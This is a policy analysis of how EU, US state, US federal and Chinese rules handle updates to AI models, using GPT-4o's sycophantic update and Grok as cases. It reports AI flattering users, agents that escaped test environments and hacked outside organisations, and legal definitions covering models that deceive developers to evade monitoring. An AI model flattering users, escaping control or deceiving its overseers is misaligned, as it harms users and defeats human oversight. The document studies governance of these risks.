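Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider (the company that sells it under its own name) must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 3(23), which Pacchiardi and colleagues quote in their study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with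 the requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. According to recital 128, a system modified in this way counts as new and should go through a new assessment.

Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that keep learning after release. Changes to these systems are not substantial modifications if the provider had already settled them at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

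Suppose a firm sells a tool that scores job applicants and retrains itself every month on new applications. If the firm documented the retraining and assessed its effects beforehand, the monthly changes need no new assessment. The firm does need a new assessment if it replaces the tool's language model with one the original assessment didn't cover and the tool no longer meets the accuracy requirements. It also needs one if it starts selling the same software for deciding whom to dismiss, because the purpose has changed.

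These rules suit a tool with a single purpose. They are harder to follow when the firm rents its model from another company, which may change the model without changing its name. The Act requires model providers to keep their documentation for such customers up to date, but the firm still has to work out how any change affects the applicants it scores.

The high-risk rules also do not apply yet. Some organisations that use high-risk systems will have to assess their effects on fundamental rights and revise the assessment if relevant elements change during use. That duty applies from 2 December 2027, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Act as passed in 2024 set the date at August 2026.

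A general chatbot such as ChatGPT is not usually a high-risk system, even if people ask it for medical advice. For changes like those to GPT-4o and Grok, the rules on models matter more.

### When a general-purpose model counts as new

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) measure models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. A model that can generate language and took more than 10^23 operations to train normally counts as general-purpose. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and its provider must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

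In the Commission's view, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run. Everything the same company does to it afterwards, before or after release, counts as part of the same model. OpenAI therefore never created a new model in the legal sense by retraining GPT-4o, and no update could trigger the duties that come with a new release.

A provider's duties continue between releases. It must keep the model's documentation up to date throughout the model's lifecycle. For a model with systemic risk, it must also assess and reduce the risks continuously, with more thorough work at regular intervals and "before key decisions". The guidelines do not specify whether shipping an update is a key decision.

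Product names are a poor guide to what counts as one model. Two numbered versions of a chatbot are the same model if and only if they share a pre-training run, and companies rarely tell the public whether they do.

An update by the original company can trigger one notification requirement with a fixed threshold. Post-training counts towards a model's total compute, so repeated updates could push a smaller model past 10^25 operations. The company would then have to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will.

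The guidelines set a separate compute threshold for other companies, which normally become the provider of a new model if they modify an existing one using more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, stresses that this threshold never applies to the original provider. If a model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, another company would have to use more than 10^25 to modify it before normally becoming the provider of a new model. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the Commission sets the threshold for a model with systemic risk at a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

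Few modifications come near these amounts, as the Commission acknowledges. A company could use 10^23 operations, a three-hundredth of the original compute in this example, to make the model much more flattering and still not become its provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* defends the high threshold as a way to let most developers build on existing models without heavy paperwork. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

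### Judging a change by behaviour or by compute

In the Joint Research Centre study, Pacchiardi and colleagues instead asked when a modified model's behaviour differs enough from the original's to make it a new model, whoever modified it. They preferred to measure behaviour directly, by comparing ratings of a model's abilities before and after a change. Because such tests take time and money, they also considered easily measured proxies that might predict a modification's effect, including its cost, its compute, the amount and variety of data, and the number of weights it changed.

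Compute is a convenient measure because a company can estimate it before changing a model, but it can be misleading. LoRA takes less compute than full fine-tuning, so the same amount of compute can have different effects depending on the method. Quantisation lowers the precision of the weights without any training, and the study marks compute as not applicable to it. Adding skills or knowledge to a model is much harder than removing them. A single compute threshold would therefore be too strict for some kinds of change and too lax for others.

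Pacchiardi and colleagues propose experiments to find out which proxies work. In one, researchers would store the weights of several models at 8, 6 and 4 bits of precision, measure how much each model's abilities changed, and check whether the number of bits predicted the change. If it did, a regulator could translate a limit on changes in behaviour into a limit on precision. Researchers would have to repeat the procedure for LoRA and other popular methods.

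They set no threshold because they consider the choice a matter of policy and law, with no technically correct answer, and because they lacked data on how many modified models each possible threshold would cover.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also considered whether developers of general-purpose models could use the exemption for planned changes that applies to high-risk systems. A developer would have to show before release that a given amount of fine-tuning could change the model's behaviour only within certain bounds. They know of no technique that can do this and are sceptical that one will appear soon, because the effect of training on new data is hard to predict before anyone has seen the data. The GPT-4o update supports their doubt, since OpenAI had the data and had tested the components separately but was still surprised by the effect of combining them.

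For general-purpose models, the Commission relies on continuous duties to cover the original developer's updates, rather than on a behavioural test or a compute threshold. The details of those duties are in a code of practice.

### When a company must update its safety report

Companies can show that they meet the Act's requirements by signing and following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Its safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, applies to models with systemic risk. A company that does not sign has to prove compliance in another way and, according to the Commission's guidelines, may receive more requests for information, including about modifications to its models.

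Before releasing a model, a company that has signed the Code must write a Model Report for the AI Office. The report describes the versions on offer, the tests and their results, and the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable. The company must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" those reasons. The Code's examples include a material change in the model's capabilities or propensities through further post-training, access to new tools, or more computing time per answer. A serious incident or a near miss can also require an update.

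If a company must update its report because of a deliberate change, it has to repeat the full risk assessment and finish the updated report before it releases the change. It may reuse the parts of earlier assessments that still hold.

| Event | What the company sends to the AI Office | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a new model | Model Report | By the release |
| Change or event that materially undermines the safety case | Updated Model Report | Five business days after the company approves the update |
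| No such event, for the company's most capable models | Updated Model Report | Every six months |
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Incident report | Two days after the company learns of the model's involvement |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | Incident report | Five days |
| Death | Incident report | Ten days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Incident report | Fifteen days |

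A company can skip the six-monthly report if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable model will follow within a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every risk the company has identified. The last exception applies only if the model scores no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the company knows of no difference between the two models that could materially raise the risk. A company acting in good faith may also send a full report up to 15 business days late if it promptly provides an interim one.

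Each updated report must include a changelog with a version number and date. This would give the AI Office a history that the public lacks, although the version number refers to the report rather than the model. The report need not identify the exact snapshot the company tested or include a hash of its weights, so an official might be unable to match the report to the model on the company's servers.

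The Code also contains a limited form of the safe harbour that Abraham and Bucknall propose. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released versions, and to the versions with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. But signatories set the criteria for choosing evaluators, and they don't have to provide access if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer".

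### Which values the listed risks cover

Every signatory must assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation is the risk closest to a chatbot's everyday behaviour. Samwald and colleagues describe it as strategically distorting beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or important decision-makers.

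The instruction that made Grok ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump resembles this description, since somebody wrote it to change what many people would read. GPT-4o's flattery fits less well, because OpenAI did not plan to distort anyone's beliefs when it trained the model on users' approval.

Signatories must also look for other risks, and the Code's list of these is much broader. It mentions public mental health, freedom of expression, non-discrimination, privacy and democratic processes. Its possible sources of risk include discriminatory bias, a tendency to produce misinformation, and disregard for human values. A company that took the list seriously would have good reason to test for sycophancy.

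A risk counts as systemic, however, only if it has a significant impact on the EU market, can spread at scale, and is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Flattery or political slant in a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could meet the first two conditions. It is doubtful that either meets the third, because a fairly weak model can flatter people or follow an instruction to leave out a politician's name. The company makes the first judgement on this and also writes the criteria for which risks are acceptable.

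The AI Office receives information about values outside these risks but has little to enforce. A Model Report must include the system prompt and state the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions and which topics it should refuse. OpenAI could presumably take much of this from its Model Spec. An official could compare the model with the company's description, but a mismatch alone would not appear to break the Code.

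### The rules applied to the GPT-4o update

OpenAI had no duty under these rules to report its April 2025 update, because the obligations for general-purpose models only began on 2 August 2025. Even if OpenAI had made the same update after that date, the obligations might not have applied immediately. Providers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the guidelines apply this deadline to the model's entire lifecycle, including later updates. A company that keeps retraining an old model can therefore benefit from the delay for longer than one that releases a new model.

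If the model had instead come out after August 2025, its training had taken more than 10^25 operations, and its developer had signed the Code, the update still would not create a new model. Any duty to report or reassess the model would then depend on whether the update materially undermined the developer's safety case.

There is a good argument that it did. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' approval, and one of the Code's examples is further post-training that changes a model's propensities. But a compliance officer who saw the company's mostly favourable results before the launch could have decided in good faith that the safety case still stood. OpenAI would then have owed the AI Office no new report and would not have had to repeat the full assessment.

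If the officer had decided otherwise, the developer would have had to finish a new assessment before the launch. That assessment might have caught the flattery, but only if the developer had identified a risk to which flattery was relevant. Notice to the AI Office would have been less useful. If the developer had approved the updated report on Wednesday 23 April, the day before the rollout began, it could have sent the report as late as 30 April, when OpenAI had already restored the old model.

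Once the fault was apparent, on Sunday 27 April, the developer would have had stronger grounds to update its report, but it would only have had to do so within a "reasonable" time. The 15-day deadline for an incident report would have applied if the developer had learned that the model had seriously harmed someone's mental health. A user who only pretended to have an eating disorder suffered no such harm, though the exchange might count as a near miss.

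The greatest difference would have come afterwards, when officials could have asked the developer why it overruled its testers instead of relying on what it chose to put in a blog post. Signatories must keep a record of the key decisions in their risk assessments and show it to the AI Office on request.

### The AI Office's powers and first requests

The Commission could not enforce the duties for the first year after they began. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, and require a company to reduce a risk or recall a model. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

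The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models. A tester whose concerns about an update were dismissed could now report them, as could a start-up whose assistant suddenly behaved differently. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, confirmed that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright but did not name the companies, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

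On 11 September, the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier said publicly that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. The Commission would not say which model versions were available in the EU (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would require this information. The Commission may well have had it, but outsiders have no official list to consult.

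In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about cyberattacks by AI systems that had got out of control, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents.

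The Commission followed up in November. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December and that formal investigations could open that month.

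The AI Office began using its powers within weeks and did not rely only on voluntary answers. But it had not announced a formal investigation more than three months after its first requests. Public accounts of its questions cover security, safety incidents and copyright, but not updates that changed a model's manner or political slant.

### Whether these rules are enough

A defender of the EU's approach can point out that it covers every update in principle. A company gains nothing by calling a change minor or keeping the old product name, because its duties never lapse. Requiring a report on every update would bring the AI Office hundreds of reports a year from the leading developers, most of them about harmless changes. Under the present rules, companies decide which updates to report, and officials can demand their records and fine those that decide badly, which gives companies a reason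 to err on the side of reporting.

This argument is strongest for dangerous capabilities. If an update makes a model much better at finding weaknesses in software, the company will probably measure the improvement, the Code lists the risk, and the company clearly has to reassess the model before release.

The Act is weaker on changes to a model's values. The company decides whether a change is material, and it may not have a test for the propensity that changed. The AI Office can overrule that decision only if it learns of the update, and it may get no more notice than the public of a change the company considers harmless. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other organisations object that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results.

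More inspectors would help with false declarations, but OpenAI's misjudgement of GPT-4o was apparently an honest mistake. To catch such mistakes, the AI Office would need to hear about updates that developers believe are safe. The component trigger that Abraham and Bucknall propose would give the office this information without requiring a new risk assessment each time, provided it also covered weights. The Commission could already use its power to demand information to get a list of a company's recent changes, but the company might have replaced some of the listed versions by the time the list arrived.

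## US state laws and the federal accord on frontier AI

Under the EU's code of practice, a company must reassess a model when a change undermines the company's case that the model is safe. Laws in California, New York and Illinois instead require a developer to publish a report when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. None of the three legislatures defined how large a modification has to be, leaving that to the developers.

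California acted first, with its legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025). New York followed with the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version on 19 December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The governor of Illinois signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. The three laws use nearly identical wording on changed models, although *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork of state laws.

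### Which companies and models the laws cover

The laws apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. That is ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Later training counts towards the total, so a company could push a model past the threshold by updating it. Only a handful of models exceed it today, according to Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The laws cover developers based anywhere, as long as people in these states can use their models.

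Many updates fall outside the state laws. A company could retrain a small, fast model that most of its users talk to every day and have no obligations under them, because the model took too little computing power to train.

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to. It counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. All frontier developers must publish reports on their models and report serious incidents, but only large ones face fines if they fail to.

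### What companies must publish and report

A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework, a document that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification.

A company must also publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report gives the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. It also summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators in them. The company can put all of this in a system card. In Illinois the summaries must be machine-readable, which would help anyone comparing results from one version to the next.

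The company does not have to identify in its report which snapshot it tested or explain what has changed since the previous version. It can therefore comply fully without providing the chain of custody that Abraham and Bucknall looked for.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Report on a new or substantially modified model | By release | By release | By release |
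| Report on a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

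The start date for transparency reports in Illinois is debatable. The law's text applies the 2028 date to frameworks and audits, but McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, applies it to transparency reports too. In all three states, a company that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury from an incident must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

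The fines are small by European standards. For a company with annual revenue just over $500 million, a $1 million fine is about 0.2% of revenue, while the EU's maximum fine is at least €15 million.

New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a disclosure statement with the state, which will publish a list of filers. The statement names the company, its main owners and the people officials should contact. This creates a register of companies rather than the register of models that McKernon and colleagues proposed, so a developer could replace every model it offers without having to amend its statement.

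### How each company defines a substantial modification

Each framework must describe how the developer decides whether a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". The states can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework, so its definition is binding. If OpenAI promised a report after every round of post-training, California's attorney general could sue if the company skipped one.

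This arrangement also gives companies a reason to promise little. A developer with a precise, broad definition risks a fine each time it overlooks an update, while a competitor with a vague definition is much harder to catch. A developer can also change its definition if it publishes the new text and a justification. Zhu's study of safety frameworks found that such explanations often leave out the promises a company has weakened.

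There is a reasonable case for leaving the definition open. Even Pacchiardi and colleagues, who studied the question in detail, did not name a threshold. Legislators who set a number in 2025 might well have chosen the wrong one, and developers know more than they do about which changes affect their models. If companies published their definitions, officials could at least compare them and adopt the best one.

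California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year. This requirement does not cover the term "substantial modification". An earlier draft of the law would have let the attorney general change by regulation which developers it covers, but legislators removed that power, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

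New York has more room to act because the amended RAISE Act allows the new office to write rules and to consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. When Hochul signed the first version of the Act, she complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended Act is no more specific about modified models, but the office could presumably define a substantial modification, or require a dated log of updates, without waiting for the legislature.

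### What the laws count as harm

All three laws are about catastrophic risk. They define it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
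- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Companies must report four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is harm that results from a catastrophic risk. The second is death or injury after someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without permission, and the third is death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

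Flattery does not fit these definitions, even when it causes serious harm. Suppose an update leads a chatbot to encourage a hundred people, in separate conversations, to stop taking their medication, and most become gravely ill. More than 50 people would be harmed, but the separate conversations would probably not count as a single incident, and telling patients what they want to hear is not one of the three listed acts.

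Political slant is further from meeting the definitions because it can occur without injuring anyone or damaging property. xAI said the instruction that made Grok ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump was unauthorised. The laws cover unauthorised modification, but only of a model's weights and only if death or injury follows.

The laws cover some forms of dishonesty. A company may have to report a model that deceives its developer, even if nobody has been harmed. The laws also list theft by false pretence, so an AI agent that defrauded people on an enormous scale might be covered. But they would not normally cover a chatbot that misleads a user about a medicine, a politician or its own instructions.

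These laws are deliberately narrow. The California Legislature wrote of "targeted interventions" and of sparing smaller companies behind the frontier. A legislator who mainly fears a biological attack has good reason to keep arguments about how a chatbot talks to people out of the same statute, since those arguments could take up most of the regulator's time. As a result, the laws give officials no standard for the values a model shows in ordinary conversation.

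### The GPT-4o update under the state laws

OpenAI released its flattering version of GPT-4o before any of these laws took effect. It has not disclosed how much computing power it used to train GPT-4o, so outsiders can't be sure it would have counted as a frontier model. We assume here that it would have, and that OpenAI had already published a framework.

OpenAI's compliance staff would first have checked whether the update met the company's own definition of a substantial modification. Because frameworks deal with catastrophic risk, that definition would most naturally refer to dangerous capabilities. A reward signal based on thumbs-up ratings does not make a model noticeably better at designing weapons or attacking computers. OpenAI could therefore have decided in good faith that it owed no report, as it could have under the EU's code.

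If OpenAI had used a broad definition that covered every round of post-training, it would have had to publish a transparency report by Thursday 24 April, when the rollout began. The public would have learned that GPT-4o was changing. But the report would have summarised tests for catastrophic risk, and the update might have done well on all of them. OpenAI would not have had to mention the new reward signal or its testers' unease, or to file an incident report when it withdrew the update a few days later.

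SB 53's whistleblower protection would have given the testers little help. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk or has broken the Act. Someone who thought a model's behaviour felt slightly off would meet neither condition.

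A different California law requires developers to publish documentation about their training data when they offer Californians a generative AI system or a substantial modification of one, according to the legislature's summary of existing law in SB 53. This duty began in January 2026 and does not depend on catastrophic risk. Under such a rule, OpenAI might have had to disclose that it was training GPT-4o on users' ratings, though readers would still have had to guess how that would affect the model. States have turned to consumer protection law to address the flattery itself, as the attorneys general did in their suits against OpenAI.

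### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI had signed. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the accord as a four-point plan that keeps the United States on a path of self-regulation. Microsoft and Amazon, whose cloud services host other developers' models, did not sign the accord.

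The accord set no dates. On 3 December the companies, with SpaceX now representing xAI, agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an auditor from outside the company | End of December 2026 |
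| Publish a schedule for introducing technical controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt basic company standards for the controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the accord | End of January 2027 |

All of these commitments are voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no set date by which they must finish. A company that missed a deadline would break a public promise to the White House but would face no fine under the accord.

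None of the five commitments mentions updates. An auditor who monitors a model's safety would presumably look at more than one version of it, but the companies have not publicly committed to this. The technical controls also have a fairly narrow purpose, which is to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That wording fits an AI agent breaking out of a test environment much better than a chatbot that has started to flatter people.

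Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the accord's approach to auditing a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells AI audits, so it could gain from stricter rules about who may do them. But the question matters because an auditor who depends on a company for future work has a reason to be lenient.

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor every year to check whether they have followed the rules on frameworks and transparency reports. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have technical expertise and can see unredacted documents, although the developer may insist on review at its own offices and forbid copying. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

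An Illinois auditor would have a good reason to examine updates, even though the law's audit rules do not mention them. To check whether a transparency report is missing, the auditor needs a list of the year's changes and the company's reasons for treating each one as minor. This review could expose a company that ignores its own definition of a major change. But it could not correct a definition that is too narrow, and it might come many months after the update.

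A federal law could change the states' role. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and all three states can let companies meet their incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal rule. To qualify in Illinois, the federal rule must also require independent audits.

### The case against notice for every change

A state could go further and require notice of every update. Developers would probably resist, since industry groups opposed even SB 53. An earlier California State Assembly committee analysis lists the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress among the bill's opponents, while the California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups opposed it unless legislators amended it. A broader duty also faces serious objections about cost, delay and secrecy.

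How much work a notice takes depends almost entirely on what it has to contain. Suppose a developer makes 100 updates a year. If each notice takes 40 hours, the total is 4,000 hours, or about two full-time employees. If each update needs a new risk assessment that takes 2,000 hours, the total is 200,000 hours, or about 100 employees. A company with $500 million in revenue can easily afford two employees for this work, but needing 100 would be a heavy burden and would pull safety staff away from the changes that deserve their attention. The staff time required is a strong argument against reassessing every update, but not against recording each one.

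Delay is a more serious problem, because some updates repair dangerous faults. If OpenAI had needed to give a week's notice before its emergency edit to GPT-4o's prompt, the harm from the earlier update would have continued for another week. Developers also need to block a newly discovered attack within hours, before more people learn how to use it.

However, a duty to give notice need not include a waiting period. The three states already accept transparency reports at release, and notice of an urgent repair could be due a few days after the repair. New York and Illinois expect companies to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, when staff are likely to be at their busiest, so companies should be able to send a short note about a changed filter in less time.

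Companies also have legitimate secrets. A detailed description of a new filter could show attackers what the old one missed, and a description of a new training method could help competitors. The existing laws deal with similar problems by letting companies redact published documents and exempting incident reports from public records laws. A state could receive notices of updates in confidence and publish only the date and the kind of change.

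Confidential filing would still leave some risk, because a state office that held every leading developer's prompts and filter settings would be an attractive target for hackers. Companies could reduce that risk by filing only the date, the component they changed and a hash of the new version, and keeping the contents until an official asked for them. The official could then use the hash to check that the file was the one the company had registered.

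## Governments that test models against named values: China and US federal purchasing

China's government and the US federal government have each written down values for chatbots, on matters such as how to discuss politics or treat a distressed user, and attached duties to them. The EU's code and the laws of California, New York and Illinois give officials few standards on such matters. China applies its values to chatbots that the public can use, while the US government applies its own only to models that federal agencies buy. A company that dislikes the US values can therefore give up the federal contract and keep selling to everyone else.

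### China's interim measures

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and six other government bodies issued interim rules on generative AI in July 2023. The rules took effect on 15 August and cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not research or a company's internal use.

Article 4 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023, in AGORA's unofficial English translation) lists the values. Services must uphold the "Core Socialist Values", the Communist Party's official set of political and moral values. They may not produce content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image, undermines national unity or promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred or obscenity. Providers must also work to prevent discrimination, respect privacy and copyright, avoid endangering people's physical or psychological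 well-being, and make answers more accurate. A chatbot that praised a user's hunger pangs could break the rule on well-being, as it could in most countries with a similar rule. But the ban on harming the nation's image can make even a true statement about the government a violation.

An April 2023 draft of China's rules would have required a security assessment for every service offered to the public. The final text requires one only for services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", according to the Library of Congress (2023). A general chatbot presumably has both, so it would still need an assessment.

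Providers' duties continue after launch. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, correct the model through further training and report to the authorities. Inspectors can require a provider to explain its training data, labelling rules and algorithms. Where no other law sets a penalty, they can issue a warning or order a correction, and suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can have other agencies take "technical measures", which in practice can mean blocking it.

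### How a company files a model

The company tests its model first, then the provincial internet office tests it, and then the CAC reviews it. The Guangzhou Municipal Government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local firms, lists what the company submits: a security assessment report, its labelling rules, the keywords it blocks, its test questions and access to its API. The company also provides two kinds of test account, one with its moderation layer switched on and one without.

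Officials who use both accounts can tell whether a model answers acceptably by itself or only because a filter catches its bad answers. Ofcom, which examined Grok through accounts on X, presumably could not make that comparison. If the model fails the provincial test, the company can revise its documents or adjust the model and try again, but if it fails the national review, the company has to restart the filing. A model that passes gets a filing number, which the CAC publishes.

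An app that only calls a model already on file goes through registration, a lighter procedure that requires no security assessment report. By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 services and registered 955 apps, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The totals at the end of 2025 were 748 services and 435 apps, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

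Apps must display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number. Users can therefore see which approved model an app uses, but not which version.

App stores help enforce these rules. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023) explains that one leading store removed nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps from its Chinese shop on 31 July 2023 because they lacked the required licences. In November 2026 Apple added a page where developers can declare that their apps comply with China's generative AI rules, according to TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026).

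### The national standard

A Chinese national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out how to test models against the values. It lists 31 types of risk in five groups and sets a minimum number of test questions for each type. DeepSeek, Baidu and Alibaba Cloud were among the many organisations that helped to draft the standard, which took effect on 1 November 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated it into English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

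| Group | Types of risk | Examples | Questions per type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches of core socialist values | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting violence | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, disclosure of trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering health, defamation, invasion of privacy | 20 |
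| Failure in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine, counselling or finance | 20 |

A tester draws questions at random from three question banks.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that might produce unsafe answers | 2,000 | 1,000 judged by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
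| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The last test stops a company from passing by making its model refuse all political questions. The test's questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. The 90% pass mark applies to the model's output before any filtering, which is why officials want an account without moderation.

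The standard also covers training data. A company may not use a source if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy". After filtering, people check at least 4,000 items of each kind of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable.

*Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026), a paper on how the methods for shaping a model's behaviour can serve censorship, repeats a 2024 report that companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts for the model to refuse. The current standard requires at least 2,000 test questions and 500 refusal prompts, though a cautious company may well prepare more.

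With a single pass mark for all the risks, a model can pass while failing completely on one of them. Suppose a bank of 2,000 questions contains the minimum of 20 on endangering someone's health. A random sample of 1,000 will include about ten of them. A model could give harmful answers to all ten and still score 99% if it did well on everything else. The same is true of a political risk with 50 questions, which would supply about 25 of the 1,000, although officials seem unlikely to overlook 25 calls for subversion because the average was good.

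*Cybersecurity technology* (2025), a catalogue entry, lists the standard as formally a recommendation, and the question banks are in an appendix "for reference". CSET doubts that the government can enforce the stricter parts, since Chinese developers compete fiercely and release new versions quickly. But one stated purpose of the standard is to support filing, so a company that ignored it would probably struggle to get a filing number.

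### What happens after an update

A company must have a procedure for repeating its in-house safety assessment after "important" updates, and an assessor checks that it has a record for each one. The standard does not define "important". It also does not require the company to send the new results to the CAC or wait for approval before release. Chinese developers therefore have much the same discretion as American ones have over "substantially modified" models.

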